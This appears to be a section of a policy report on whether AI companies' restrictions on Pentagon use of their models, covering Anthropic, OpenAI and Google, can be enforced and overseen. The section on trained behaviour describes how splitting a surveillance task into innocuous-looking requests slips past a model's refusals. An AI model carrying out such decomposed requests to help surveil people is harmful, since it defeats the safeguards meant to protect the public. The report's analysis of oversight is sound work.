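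Microsoft's leadership based the decision on the company's own business records because it did not read the customer's files. Israel could not stop Microsoft, but it could easily move its data elsewhere. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the data within days of the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept supplying Israel with other services, including cyber security.

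Microsoft based the decision on its own inquiry and chose what to publish from it. Irish campaigners complained to their country's data protection regulator that December about Microsoft's handling of the data, but the complaint could not force Unit 8200 to explain why it had recorded the calls.

The withdrawal shows that a large company can enforce a surveillance restriction against a friendly government and survive. It also shows that a refusal achieves little when a rival will take the customer. The Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded were probably no better protected with the recordings on another company's servers.

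### Google and Project Maven

Google's exit from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage, had a similar result. In June 2018, after staff protests, Google's managers told employees they would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir. Maven grew into the intelligence platform on which the military later used Claude.

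Officers and members of Congress criticised Google, but no public body held a formal inquiry into its decision. There was little to examine, since letting a contract expire breaks no rule. The Pentagon did not try to exclude Google from other work. By 2025 Google was one of the Pentagon's four main AI suppliers and had loosened the weapons policy it adopted after the protests.

The Pentagon could be relaxed in 2018 because Google was helping with one experimental programme. Replacing Claude in 2026 was much harder. This may explain the government's different treatment of the two companies as much as the politics of the people in charge does.

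### Price, delay and lobbying

Traditional contractors have little reason to refuse a lawful use of their products. Many have no other buyers, and they know what a weapon is for before they agree to build it.

But contractors still affect what the armed forces can do. TransDigm's prices were more than double what the auditors thought fair, so the Pentagon got fewer than half as many parts for its money. High enough prices for spare parts can ground aircraft, just as contract terms can.

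For a supplier that doesn't want to share its cost figures, delaying can work nearly as well as refusing. An official who needs a part for a grounded aircraft can't wait months for the figures. In 2019, the Pentagon began tracking companies that withhold them. But POGO, a group that investigates government waste, notes that Congress's auditors thought the record would be incomplete unless it also covered delays.

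Contractors also help write the rules. The Department of Defense says that industry requested, and has long supported, the data-rights rules that now make it hard to find a second supplier. POGO blames "industry written laws" for overpricing, and notes that earlier inspector general reports also found excess payments to Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Raytheon for spare parts. This is an advocacy group's interpretation, but the fact that TransDigm could legally refuse to hand over cost figures supports it.

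AI companies can also use price, delay and lobbying, which voters are less likely to notice than an open refusal. Newspapers reported Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon within months of the first demand, whereas the inspector general needed two years to establish what the Pentagon should have paid for 107 spare parts.

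## Whether company conditions can be enforced, seen and relied on

Anyone checking whether the Pentagon kept to Anthropic's two restrictions would need to know what officials had asked Claude to do, and Anthropic couldn't provide that information. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

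### Contract, monitoring and training

An installed copy of Claude doesn't learn from its users or degrade over time, according to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic can't change the copy remotely or see how officials use it. Emil Michael had warned in his March memorandum that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, but Anthropic can't add data to a model it has already handed over.

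The court described three layers of protection in the ordinary version of Claude. Any supplier's limits can sit in the same three places, and different people can check each one:

| Where the limit sits | How it works | Who can check it on the Pentagon's Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The customer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Only the customer's side, from its own records |
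| Monitoring | Software scores prompts for risk and can sometimes intervene | Only the customer's side: Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block anything |
| Trained behaviour | The company trains the model to refuse some requests | Anthropic before delivery, then the Pentagon and cloud providers, who test each new model |

Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual, so they depended on the Pentagon keeping its word.

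Trained behaviour is the only one of these limits that works without the customer's cooperation, but it can't reliably separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. Suppose an analyst who wants to profile Americans asks a model to tidy a table of phone locations, then to match some addresses to names, then to sort the names by places visited. Each request looks like ordinary office work, so a model can't refuse all such requests and still be useful, even though complying here would help with the surveillance. A contract can forbid this use, but the supplier probably won't find out if the customer breaks it.

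Anthropic has far more control over the next version of Claude because, as the D.C. Circuit stressed, it shapes each version through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes Michael's concern that the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights".

The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The California court noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss a hidden bias. But tests use sample prompts, so they could miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual situation.

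### What OpenAI's agreement adds to the law

OpenAI says it put limits in all three places. It published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after reaching the deal. The company listed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

The published text allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already "requires human control". If none of them does, the clause forbids nothing. The standard in the relevant Pentagon directive is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves officials wide discretion.

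The original surveillance clause had the same weakness. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" the Fourth Amendment and other rules that already bound the Pentagon. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) notes that OpenAI largely framed its published limits in terms of existing legal authorities. Fortune (2026) quotes the objection that the law would still let an agency use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans in bulk.

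The amendment OpenAI announced on 2 March addresses that objection. Sam Altman had approached Michael after the public backlash, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on new language but not yet formally signed it. The new language prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data the Pentagon has bought. The Defense Intelligence Agency thinks such purchases are lawful without a warrant, so this clause appears to restrict the government more than the law does as the Pentagon reads it.

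It is hard to say how far the amendment to OpenAI's contract limits domestic surveillance. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that this means it bans only what the law already bans. It also covers only intentional surveillance. If an agency has a model search a purchased file of phone locations for one foreign spy, the model examines the movements of thousands of Americans, but the agency can say it was deliberately tracking only the spy. Tech Policy Press asks what counts as "mass domestic surveillance" under the contract and which forms of it OpenAI believes the law permits.

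Neither of the two new clauses OpenAI published includes the Pentagon's promise that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a new agreement.

The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim that later changes in the rules would not loosen its limits. It cites the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons by date (25 January 2023), but elsewhere it refers to "Department policy" and "applicable DoD directives" without dates, and the Pentagon can rewrite both. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers' research into national security law, reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean the law at the time of signing. A court might give that stated intention some weight but would start with the text.

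### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI's better protection is probably technical. It runs its models in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" of filters and other safeguards that it controls, and it says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic never had such an arrangement for the Pentagon's Claude. If the Pentagon broke the agreement, OpenAI could end the contract and presumably the service, whereas an installed copy of Claude would have kept running. But OpenAI would first have to notice the breach, and ending the contract would risk the treatment Anthropic got.

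The company also argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which it won't supply. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but less so for a system with a reliable connection to a data centre.

OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon gives it something like the power that Michael feared Anthropic having. OpenAI says it runs and updates the filters itself, and the Pentagon signed with it three days before Michael wrote his memorandum. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or the contract may limit when OpenAI can intervene. The public can't tell, because the government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the document to The Intercept.

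The same document provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. OpenAI presents its security-cleared staff as a safeguard, but the contract describes the engineers' job as helping officials set up and use the system, which gives them a reason to please the customer. An engineer who saw misuse could complain inside OpenAI or the government, but could not lawfully describe classified work in public.

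The Pentagon wanted fewer limits in the trained model as well. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon removed it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. The denials may well be true, but the final contract can't be used to check them because the government blacked out the text under the same heading.

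In June OpenAI (2026) told Amnesty International that it designs its models not to facilitate mass domestic surveillance, persecution or other serious abuses. But it was describing its commercial standards, and models made for the Pentagon could behave differently.

### Google and the other suppliers

Google's agreement of late April seems to leave the Pentagon freer. According to an anonymous account in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that nobody should use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no veto over what the government does. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion"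 over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

If these reports are right, OpenAI and Google have nearly the same red lines but very different means of enforcing them. OpenAI can at least decide how its filters work, while Google has stated what it hopes the Pentagon won't do and agreed to loosen its filters when asked.

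Google still refuses some work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. This kind of limit is much easier to enforce than a restriction on how a customer uses a general-purpose model, because a company can decline to build a weapon without monitoring anyone.

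Employees have less influence over Google than they once did. Staff protests ended the company's work on Project Maven in 2018. More than 560 employees later signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse a classified Pentagon deal, and news of the agreement came out hours afterward, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Fortune (2026) reports that the leadership refused to give in.

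On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had announced in early March, according to The Commercial Dispatch. The Pentagon disclosed little about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use".

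### Promises that companies later changed

A clear and enforceable condition still protects the public only until the company drops it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each dropped a well-known commitment since the start of 2024:

- In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms. It said that it wanted simpler rules and that some national-security work, such as cyber security, fitted its mission. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons.
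- In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI during a global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together.
- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development, on its own if necessary, when its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

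Google and Anthropic both gave competition as a reason for dropping a promise. If competition can justify that, a company's promise is least reliable when a rival is about to take the business, which is also when a government can put the most pressure on the company.

But Anthropic kept its two restrictions on the Pentagon in the same month that it dropped the pause commitment, although it expected keeping them to cost far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth. A company that gives up one promise will not necessarily give up another, and an outsider could hardly have predicted in January which of these would survive. Keeping the pause commitment could have meant losing its place among the leading developers, which Anthropic may have judged worse for both its purpose and its profits than the loss of customers that the restrictions caused.

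A published policy is easier to change than a contract because the company can rewrite it without another party's agreement. The Pentagon had to ask Anthropic before removing restrictions from their signed contract.

### Who oversees the companies

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the March amendment fixed gaps in the original contract. But according to TechRadar, he added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. Other people can check the companies to some extent, but few can see how the military uses a model.

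A company's directors can overrule its chief executive. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's business, and Google's founders hold a majority of the votes in its parent company. These arrangements affect who decides whether to keep a restriction, but they don't give the directors a way to see whether the Pentagon is respecting it.

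Investors can support a company's conditions or press it to drop them. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and several other investors joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Other investors might reasonably prefer that a company take the Pentagon's money and avoid a lawsuit.

Anthropic has also faced public criticism. In November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its decision to drop the pause commitment. The group counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement can embarrass the company before its planned stock market listing, but it can't force the company to change course. It is also a useful warning to people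 who admired the refusal in February, because a company can be careful about how the Pentagon uses its models and still, in its critics' view, build them recklessly.

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had the companies advise it on AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own future products, so it is not an independent check on them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the arrangement is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should judge the risks. The companies know their models best, and the Pentagon also runs its own tests, but officials who depend on a supplier to understand a technology will find it harder to notice what the supplier leaves out.

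### Who oversees the Pentagon

The secretary must formally notify Congress when he excludes a supplier under the 2010 law, but Hegseth's letters about Anthropic left out the milder measures he was supposed to discuss. Congress has also had trouble learning what the replacement suppliers agreed to. On 6 July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful details of the eight agreements, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full text of each contract, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon uses AI to analyse bulk data about Americans, whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model.

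A single senator can ask such questions but can't make the Pentagon answer them. A committee could issue a subpoena or withhold money, but usually only with the majority party's support.

The Pentagon's inspector general can check the department's records to see whether it has followed a usage restriction, but the office is not fully independent of the president. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

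Courts can order officials to produce documents, but only after somebody sues. A person wrongly profiled by an agency may never find out, and a supplier content with its contract has no reason to sue. Lawfare says that nobody can assess whether a red line is enforceable without knowing what kind of contract it is in, and the government has often kept that secret too.

### What the public learned from lawsuits

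Anthropic's lawsuit is the source of most of the reliable public detail about the Pentagon's Claude, including the emails, Michael's memorandum and the evidence that the company can't control an installed model. Even Anthropic did not see the documents behind its designation until after it sued.

The Intercept also had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, to obtain more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Many pages are heavily redacted, and by September the government had released a classified-network contract for only OpenAI. The documents about Google and xAI contain no section on oversight, but the unreleased contracts might.

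The rest of the evidence is patchier. OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and added more after a backlash. Google's terms are known mainly through an anonymous source.

The public therefore knows most about the bargain that failed, which probably makes conflict between the Pentagon and its suppliers look more common than it is. Under the 2025 contracts, the companies would brief officials, train staff and join simulated exercises, and the military would share information about its missions. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits, since they had agreed to refine models for "autonomous systems" among other things. That phrase could also cover unarmed vehicles or software agents, so it doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. But without the full contracts, readers can't tell which meaning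 the parties intended.

Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. A company that won such terms by staying quiet would have good reason not to reveal them. The Pentagon would too, because the other seven might ask for the same terms.
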